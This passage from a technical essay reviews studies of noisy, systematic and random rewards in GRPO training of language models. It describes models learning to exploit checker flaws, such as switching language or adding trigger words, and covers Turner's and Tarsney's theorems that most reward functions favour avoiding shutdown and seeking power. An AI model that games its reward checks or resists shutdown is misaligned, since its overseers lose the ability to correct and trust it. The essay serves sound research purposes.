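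They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping verdicts at random and independently of one another, with five runs per setting. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also used independent flips, training several small models on mathematics. The table gives final accuracies from both experiments. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.8%.

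| Model and task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20.8% | 0.16% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 0.1 | 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition mathematics | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
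| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 0.3 | 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

The Python results fit the predicted threshold well. They are weaker evidence that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Those runs may or may not have caught up with more training.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, noise strictly lowers the accuracy that training converges to. This is compatible with the result of Rad and colleagues, who ran their experiments without the penalty. Their equations also predict lower final accuracy when it is included. It is harder to explain why, at the same error rates, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs lacked ratio clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. They report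 that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy with noisy reward by about 6 points.

J also doesn't capture a difference between false negatives and false positives. Rad and colleagues compared two settings with J = 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives. They link this gap to their result on the last stage of learning, but that result favours the setting without false negatives. The division by σ may explain the gap better. While most answers are wrong, a checker with only false negatives gives nearly every answer a 0, so σ is small and the push towards correct answers is larger.

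### Flipping answers together or separately

The effect of random errors also depends on whether they apply to a whole group of answers at once. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. In their main experiment, a flip reversed every test result for all 16 answers to a question. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its noise-free value (ignoring a small penalty for missing code, which they never flipped).

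Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The best scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. The figures for low noise are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of answers separately, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Flipping 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Flipping 10% of whole groups had lowered it by only about 1 point. Separate flips can reorder the answers within a group, whereas a whole-group flip either preserves the order or reverses it completely. Each separate-flip setting had only two runs, so the exact drops are uncertain.

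### Wrong answer keys

Many real errors are systematic rather than random. If the answer key for a question is wrong, a rule-based checker rejects every correct answer each time the question comes up, so ρ₁ = 1 and J = −ρ₀. If the key matches the model's most common wrong answer, ρ₀ is high and training reinforces that answer, even if most of the other keys are right.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answer keys taken from the model's own errors. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. They also checked the data behind an earlier claim that models learn well from entirely wrong keys, and found that at least 16% of those "wrong" keys were correct.

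They also tested errors made by people. In a sample of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries, 62% had faulty reference answers. Across five models, training on the original sample gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on a corrected version. On the mathematics data, correction methods designed for random flips did not help significantly.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile these losses with the more optimistic studies by noting that random flips and wrong keys are different kinds of error. This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most of its settings, performance stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% wrong keys, and Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems,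 deteriorated at 50%. Some of the keys counted as wrong may again have been right, or the choice of models and questions may matter more than either study could show.

Zhu and Kang found that training with keys filled with random numbers lowered accuracy to 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model. This is also puzzling, because a model almost never matches such a key, so J is close to zero and accuracy should hardly change. GRPO's scaling may be partly responsible. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match the key, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of almost 3.9, so training strongly reinforces that answer.

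### Errors a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and systematic errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a word or a format. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a perfect checker is available for comparison, and added one type of error at a time.

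Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo also ended lower with 50% false negatives. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and then improved at arithmetic.

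False negatives in real checkers can still impair learning. *TinyV* (2025) reports faster learning and better final performance in mathematics after reducing them. Gupta and Joshi report the difference as 54.5% versus 51.8%.

Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. J then fell to nearly zero and learning stalled. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" had a similar effect. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

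The two words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. Models that learned to use "Certainly" still did the sum afterwards, but those that learned to use "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the true advantage of answers containing a given phrase before training. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to a plateau.

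A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well training goes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward. Training went worse than with the wider, symmetric range, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

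Using the perfect checker at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

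## Training on rewards that carry no information

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward and under a reward set by a coin flip, but the two can affect training differently. The learner receives the same number every time under a constant reward, and a random series of ones and zeros under a coin flip.

### Groups with equal scores

In symbols, the GRPO advantage of answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G is

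Aᵢ = [rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)] / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose four answers each score 1. The mean is 1, so every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and software usually adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then 0, so the model does not change. The same happens if all four answers score 0.

If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The first answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table lists every possible outcome when each reward is set by a fair coin flip.

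| Rewards in the group | Probability | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2/16 | 0 for every answer |
| One 1 and three 0s | 4/16 | +1.73 once, −0.58 three times |
| Two 1s and two 0s | 6/16 | +1 twice, −1 twice |
| Three 1s and one 0 | 4/16 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 once |

When a coin toss decides each answer's reward regardless of its content, every answer is equally likely to be rewarded. Averaged over all possible tosses, each answer's advantage is zero, and so is the update to the model. But a training run uses only one sequence of tosses, so the model's weights change at almost every step, and the changes need not cancel out. After n independent updates of similar size, the typical distance from the starting weights grows with √n.

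Gupta and Joshi note that groups in which every answer gets the same score are common even when the checker is correct. A question may be so easy that every answer is right, or so hard that every answer is wrong. Some training methods discard such groups.

### Rules that react to a constant

GRPO ignores a constant score because it subtracts the group's mean. Learning rules without such a subtraction can behave differently. In *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973), Cross proposed a rule for a learner that keeps a probability for each action and receives rewards between 0 and 1. When an action with probability p earns a reward r, its probability rises and the probability q of each other action falls:

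p ← p + αr(1 − p)

q ← q − αrq

As in Q-learning, α is the step size. Any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, even if the other actions would have earned just as much.

Suppose every action earns c. The learner chooses a given action with probability p, and the action then gains αc(1 − p). With probability 1 − p the learner chooses something else, and the action loses αcp. Its expected change is

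p × αc(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αcp = 0.

The probabilities still change at every step, and over time they move towards 0 or 1. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. Its average after one step is (1 − α²c²) times its previous value, so it shrinks towards zero, and the learner ends up choosing one action almost every time. Since the expected value of p never changes, the chance that the learner settles on an action equals that action's initial probability. A learner that starts with 40% on S, 30% on A, 20% on B and 10% on C settles on S in 40% of runs and on C in 10%.

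Rewarding by coin flip instead of a constant leaves the odds of each final outcome unchanged, but training reaches that outcome sooner. At α = 0.1, the average of p(1 − p) halves about every 277 steps with a constant reward of 0.5, and about every 138 steps when a coin flip sets the reward to 1 or 0. The average reward is 0.5 in both cases, but the coin flip produces fewer, larger updates.

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that a learning model of this kind approaches the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory in a continuous-time limit. There, an action's probability p grows in proportion to p times the gap between the action's payoff and the average payoff, so equal payoffs produce no movement. Random drift vanishes in the limit because halving the step size α doubles the time it takes to learn a real difference in payoffs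 but quadruples the time it takes to settle on one action by chance.

Under Cross's rule, adding the same amount to every payoff speeds up the drift. In *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999) tested how such an addition affects learning in simple decision tasks.

With Q-learning, the effect of a constant reward depends on the starting estimates. In a one-off choice between four outcomes that each give a reward of 0.5, with α = 0.1 and all estimates starting at 0, the estimate for the first outcome tried rises to 0.05, making it the highest. After n tries an outcome's estimate is 0.5(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so the outcome with the most tries has the highest estimate. Apart from occasional exploration, the learner therefore stays with the outcome it tried first. If the estimates start at 1 instead, each try lowers an estimate towards 0.5, so the learner switches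 to the outcome it has tried least and rotates through all four. If coin flips determine the rewards, the estimates keep fluctuating, and a run of low rewards can make the learner switch to a different outcome.

### When every answer scores zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied constant reward in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip. In the hard version, the star had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never found a correct path, so every answer scored 0. With a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the success rate stayed at zero because the rewards provided no learning signal.

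Three methods designed for scarce rewards also failed. Two of them score the intermediate steps of an answer by how often attempts to continue from each step succeed. No attempt succeeded, so these scores were constant too. The third rewards a model for getting at least one of several attempts right. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried it on an easier star with five branches of five nodes, where nearly every attempt still failed at first. The method penalized failed answers so heavily that the model began repeating the same characters.

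Mixing in an equal number of the easier graphs let the model eventually learn the hard task with ordinary GRPO-style training. It could sometimes solve the easier graphs, so its rewards varied. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help. The model learned shortcuts for them that failed on the larger star.

### A large gain from coin flips

A coin-flip reward gives GRPO something to act on at nearly every step. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting changes to the model were not aimless, as one would expect them to be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on the DeepScaleR problem set, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and no penalty for straying from the reference policy. One run rewarded correct answers, while another gave each answer a 1 or a 0 with equal probability.

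Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had gained 29.1 points with true rewards and 21.4 points with rewards assigned by coin flip. GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean, so the coin flips penalised correct answers as often as they rewarded them. Rewarding the many answers that happened to be correct therefore doesn't explain the gain from coin flips.

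Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. At 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain a reward of 1, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 questions. At a probability of 0, all scores within each group were equal and the model did not change.

Most other models did not show this gain. Llama and OLMo models stayed roughly level or got worse under coin flips, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps. The gain also depended on the test. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a competition for strong school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with coin flips and 15.3 with true rewards. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

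### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 contained code, even though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. Under coin-flip rewards, the share with code eventually reached 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

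Other models did not already get better results by writing code, so writing more of it would not have helped them. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code. OLMo2-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code.

The habit can be brought out without training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, its score rose by 15 points. A prompt containing a passage of Latin placeholder text raised the score from 49.4% to 68.8%, about two points below the score after coin-flip training. The initial score evidently understated what the model could do.

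### Low starting scores and memorised answers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers on training with little or no supervision. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template was one cause of the low starting scores. The template wraps each question in conversation markers, which the base model had never learned to use. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher, and the gains from training mostly brought it up to that level.

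They also found signs that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the full question, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem.

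Wu and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the effect of random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with true rewards improved it steadily. Rewards assigned by coin flip made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that the earlier gains came from leaked test problems, not from general mathematical ability.

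The leak is hard to dispute, but the inference to memorisation is less secure. Besides being new, the problems differed from those in MATH-500 because they were long calculations with fractions and powers, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with these. The result therefore fits memorisation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with random or deliberately wrong rewards. One of their measures was perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. As training on wrong rewards progressed, perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

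Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. Copying the activity in layers 18 to 20 reproduced much of the improvement, and strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the affected layers could raise or lower scores on the contaminated tests. The team interprets these layers as a trigger for retrieving stored answers.

These are the most detailed experiments on the mechanism, although they may overstate the role of memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a better format or more code could also turn a wrong answer into a right one. They treated MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because its scores changed sharply, but when Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it could complete only 0.37% of the MinervaMath problems. On LiveMathBench,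 the model made small gains on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute these gains to formatting and existing ability, so even on their account memory is not the only factor.

### Clipping

Training could improve a model's results by strengthening memorised answers and useful habits, but this does not explain why updates that average to zero would strengthen them. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, the limit GRPO places on how far one batch of answers can move the model.

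The algorithm compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the probability has risen by more than 20%, the limit Shao and colleagues set, the algorithm stops raising it for tokens in rewarded answers but still lowers it for tokens in penalised ones. If the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the algorithm can only raise it. The updates therefore no longer average zero, even though the advantages do.

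The limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argue that training therefore favours what the model was already likely to do, such as writing code.

Shao and colleagues removed clipping using three methods, and on average the gains disappeared. When they switched clipping off, however, results varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high scores. For the other two methods, they made only one update per batch, so no token could reach a clipping limit. Scores then stayed in a narrow range, but the model also received an eighth as many updates, which by itself could have prevented a large change. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their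 revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping as the explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested other algorithms on the same model in 2025. RLoo compares each reward with the average of the other answers' rewards, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. Its expected update under coin-flip rewards is exactly zero. RLoo and a second method, REBEL, left the model's performance flat with random rewards and improved it with true ones. GRPO and its predecessor PPO, which both use clipping, changed performance considerably. One GRPO run improved the model and another made it worse.

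Oertell and colleagues also reproduced the bias without a language model. They used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two equally good options, and the policy tended towards the one that was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, a simpler method without clipping, did not produce this tendency. The result supports the view that GRPO favours behaviour that is already likely, but it does not show that this behaviour will be good.

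Chen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about clipping. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using Shao and colleagues' main settings. In their runs, performance could decline with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that, with these settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large on average as the correction from clipping.

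That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. The ordinary part of the update points in a random direction each time, so its total over n updates grows only with √n, whereas the total from a consistent bias would grow with n. A bias one seventeenth as large could therefore match it after about 17², or 289, updates. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence, because if they often improve, clipping cannot be necessary for a gain. Still, results differ so much between runs, and this model is so sensitive to its prompt, that a few unusual runs or a small difference in set-up could perhaps account for the conflict.

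Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes the model's answers less varied. Entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. But performance improved in some runs of each kind, so greater confidence cannot by itself explain the gain.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that coin-flip rewards are more likely to help a model that already answers most training questions correctly. They report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers, improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed as training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, made no comparable gains. When they trained on harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without clear improvement, while the stronger R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B improved early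 on.

These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen's mathematics models. They are weaker evidence against memorisation, because Chen and colleagues note signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama.

Chen and colleagues compare coin-flip rewards with true rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, true rewards would give the correct answers a combined push of n(G − n)/G, before division by the standard deviation. They treat the shortfall from this value as damage. In a group of 16, the expected damage is 4 with eight correct answers, 3 with twelve and about 0.9 with fifteen. The variance of the damage falls in the same proportion, which would explain why stronger models have steadier training curves.

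The small expected damage to strong models does not explain why their scores should rise. When rewards are coin flips, the average push towards correct answers is zero, however many of a model's 16 answers are correct. The expected damage is small for a strong model only because true rewards would not have pushed it much either. The formula also gives the same expected damage for a model with one correct answer in 16 as for a model with fifteen. Either something else must push the models towards correct answers, or the gains must depend on lucky runs.

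### The starting checkpoint and the prompt

Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the answers a model writes from the effect of how it responds to training. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after the start of a second stage with more specialised data. Both checkpoints wrote answers to generated arithmetic problems, and coin flips determined the rewards. Mao and colleagues then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, with 16 runs per combination. Within a set, both checkpoints saw identical answers and rewards.

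| Source of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. In the second row, however, nearly all of the average gain comes from the best run, which gained 66.5 points. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each. The last row is more convincing, since the average gain there is still almost 12 points without the best run.

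Identifying the best run also requires information that the coin does not provide. A researcher can identify the run that reached 80% only by checking its answers against the correct ones, so a developer without an answer key could not tell which of the 16 models to keep.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so that no correct answer existed. They trained a somewhat later OLMo-2 checkpoint on these prompts with random rewards, using 32 runs per condition, and tested it on real problems. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all runs. They found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

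The model must have improved because the instruction prompted it to produce something resembling mathematical reasoning, which some sequences of random updates then strengthened. The coin cannot have caused the improvement by happening to reward correct answers, because there were none. Memorised test answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the test problems were newly generated.

Mao and colleagues describe three stages in the development of OLMo-2. Early checkpoints hardly improved even with true rewards. Later ones improved with true rewards but little with random ones, and checkpoints from the second training stage could make large gains with either. The checkpoints ranked in a similar order under supervised fine-tuning with the numbers hidden. That method uses neither rewards nor clipping, so the differences between checkpoints are probably not just a side effect of GRPO. Clipping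 may still have played a role in the runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which used a different model, data and training method.

Despite their disagreements, none of these studies attributes a gain to anything the model learned from the random rewards. In each account, the model already had the ability that raised its score, whether that was writing code, recalling an answer or following an instruction to reason step by step. Training on random rewards made it use that ability more often, through a bias in the algorithm, luck or both. In the lay summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers testing a new training method also train the same model on uninformative rewards, to see how much of the improvement occurs anyway.

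## Randomly drawn reward functions: each draw ranks the outcomes

Once a reward function has been drawn, the agent optimises it like any other. In the draw shown earlier, the rewards were 0.31 for S, 0.74 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.58 for C. An optimal agent that knows these numbers chooses "on" and then A every time it faces the choice.

Someone who doesn't know the numbers can still work out how likely each choice is to be optimal. Four independent draws from the same continuous distribution are equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders. S is highest in six of them, so "off" is optimal with probability 1/4 and "on" with probability 3/4. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect these probabilities, because they depend only on the order of the draws.

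An agent that ignored its rewards and picked one of the four outcomes at random would also shut down a quarter of the time. But the same agent would shut down on some runs and not on others, whereas with randomly drawn reward functions, a quarter of the agents always shut down and the rest never do.

### Ties

Turner and colleagues prove that ties have probability zero under any continuous draw. They describe each policy by the discounted time it spends in each state, so its return is the sum of the states' rewards weighted by those times. Two policies with different weights have the same return only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation. With three states, the reward functions that satisfy it form a plane in three-dimensional space. A plane has no volume, so a continuous draw has probability zero of landing on it.

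The constant functions lie on every such plane, so the four-outcome draw will not produce a constant function. The result covers only policies that lead to different futures, because two buttons with the same effect tie under every reward function.

*Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows a similar result for agents that maximise average reward. In almost all environments, a small enough change in the rewards leaves the same choices optimal.

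Ties return if the draw is not continuous. Suppose we flip a coin once for each of the four outcomes and fix that outcome's reward at 1 for heads and 0 for tails. There are 16 equally likely reward functions.

| Values | Draws out of 16 | Optimal first choice |
|---|---|---|
| S is 1, the others are all 0 | 1 | "Off" only |
| S is 0, at least one other is 1 | 7 | "On" only |
| S is 1, at least one other is 1 | 7 | Either |
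| All are 0 | 1 | Either |

"Off" is optimal with probability 9/16 and "on" with probability 15/16. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because both actions are optimal in half of the draws. All four outcomes tie with probability 1/8, when the draw is four heads or four tails.

The agent's behavior now depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses "off" whenever "off" is optimal, it shuts down with probability 9/16. If it chooses "on" whenever "on" is optimal, the probability is 1/16. Tossing a coin when both are optimal gives 5/16, and choosing uniformly at random among the best outcomes gives 1/4. With a continuous draw, all four rules give 1/4.

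### Optimality probability and POWER

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the probability, over the random draw of the reward function, that at least one optimal policy takes it. The figures 9/16 and 15/16 are optimality probabilities. Unless ties are negligible, they don't match the probabilities that the agent will take those actions.

A second measure concerns states. Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an optimal agent does from a state, averaged over the draw. If V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s and R(s) is the reward in s itself, then

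POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into a per-step average, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

In the four-outcome example, an agent in S can only stay there. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, S has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent choosing between A, B and C gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

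An action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The action leading to the higher-POWER state is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other with probability 2/3, because going to the higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions. The two measures can differ because POWER averages how good the best option is, while optimality probability measures only how often an action is best.

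POWER also assumes that the agent can find its best option. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say a person has the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each reward function.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Both measures depend on the draw. If the draw always gives 1 to S and 0 to everything else, S has a POWER of 1, the choice between A, B and C has a POWER of 0, and "off" is certain to be optimal. Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements to get a result that holds for every draw. The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions obtained by reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way.

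The numbers 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest number falls on S in six of them, so six favour "off" and 18 favour "on". The table repeats the count for other sets of numbers.

| Numbers to assign | Members of the orbit | Only "on" optimal | Only "off" optimal | Both optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
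| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues count "on" as favoured for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour "on" as strictly favour "off". Ties don't count for either side. In the fourth row, one function strictly favours "on" and none strictly favours "off", so "on" is favoured even though "off" is also optimal for the other three, which are ties.

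The proof pairs each function that makes "off" strictly better with one that makes "on" strictly better. In a function of the first kind, S has the highest number. Swapping the numbers of S and A gives A the highest number, which makes "on" strictly better. Different functions stay different after the swap, so the functions favouring "off" cannot outnumber those favouring "on". Swapping S with B or C also works, which explains the three-to-one majority when all four numbers differ.

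The constant function has only itself in its orbit, because rearranging four equal numbers changes nothing. The counts for "on" and "off" are both 0, and since 0 is at least 0, the theorem holds. It also holds with "on" and "off" exchanged, so it gives no reason to expect either.

Turner and colleagues also apply orbits to whole probability distributions, by rearranging which state gets which random number. Four independent draws from the same distribution again have an orbit with one member, because relabelling identical draws changes nothing. Yet "on" is favoured here, with probability 3/4 against 1/4. Each function drawn from the distribution ranks the outcomes, even though the distribution treats them all alike. The 24 orders that appear as separate members of a single function's orbit all occur within this one distribution, with equal probability. The constant function doesn't rank the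 outcomes, whether it is taken as a single function or as a distribution.

### Larger environments

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for larger environments. Suppose that swapping pairs of states turns every future available after one action into a future available after a second action, and that the agent cannot reach the states involved in any other way. Then the second action is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as the first, whatever the discount factor.

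Few environments are that symmetrical, but a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time applies more widely. If there are at least three states in which an agent can stay for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, but it will tend not to stay there for good. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it can end up elsewhere only if it never enters that state.

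In the video game Pac-Man, for example, when a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state with no exit, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Avoiding the ghosts is therefore optimal for most reward functions, though very few of them resemble the game's real score.

The probability that "off" is optimal depends on how far the agent looks ahead. Suppose "on" leads first to a corridor with its own randomly drawn reward, and then to A, B and C. An agent with γ = 0 compares S only with the corridor, so "off" is optimal with probability 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops affecting the choice and the probability falls to 1/4.

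Chess programs show a related effect, called the Beal effect. A program that scores positions at random plays better when it searches more moves ahead. Moves that leave it more options give it more random scores to choose from, so it tends to pick them. Having more options is usually an advantage in chess.

### Draws that guarantee a preference for power

Counting the members of an orbit gives them all equal weight. Tarsney instead asks what an agent will probably do when its utility function is drawn at random in any way that meets the three conditions given earlier: symmetry, a nonzero chance for every region of possible functions, and no chance of a constant function. Tarsney compares sets of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

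Suppose that an agent that chooses "on" can still choose S afterwards. "On" then offers every lottery that "off" offers, and more, so it is strictly better unless S is the best outcome, in which case the two are equally good. With four independent continuous draws, the agent strictly prefers "on" with probability 3/4 and is indifferent with probability 1/4. If it tosses a coin when indifferent, it chooses "on" with probability 7/8. Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this result. If one action offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first action, but not certain to.

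The choice is certain only if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose "off" now leads to each of the four outcomes with 25% probability, while "on" lets the agent choose any lottery. However the agent ranks the outcomes, it can improve on the "off" lottery by moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one. By Proposition 2, a random agent then chooses "on" with probability 1.

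This argument requires one outcome to be better than another. Under a constant utility function, shifting probability between outcomes leaves expected utility unchanged, so the agent is indifferent. Tarsney excludes constant functions because a system with one has no goals. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict what agents do, but Proposition 2 therefore cannot support any conclusion about a system that values all outcomes equally.

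An agent that strictly prefers more power will also accept some cost or risk to get it. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so that the even lottery after "off" is worth 0.525. Choosing "on" now carries a probability p of an accident that leaves the agent in C, the worst outcome. It is still the better choice if

0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p > 0.525,

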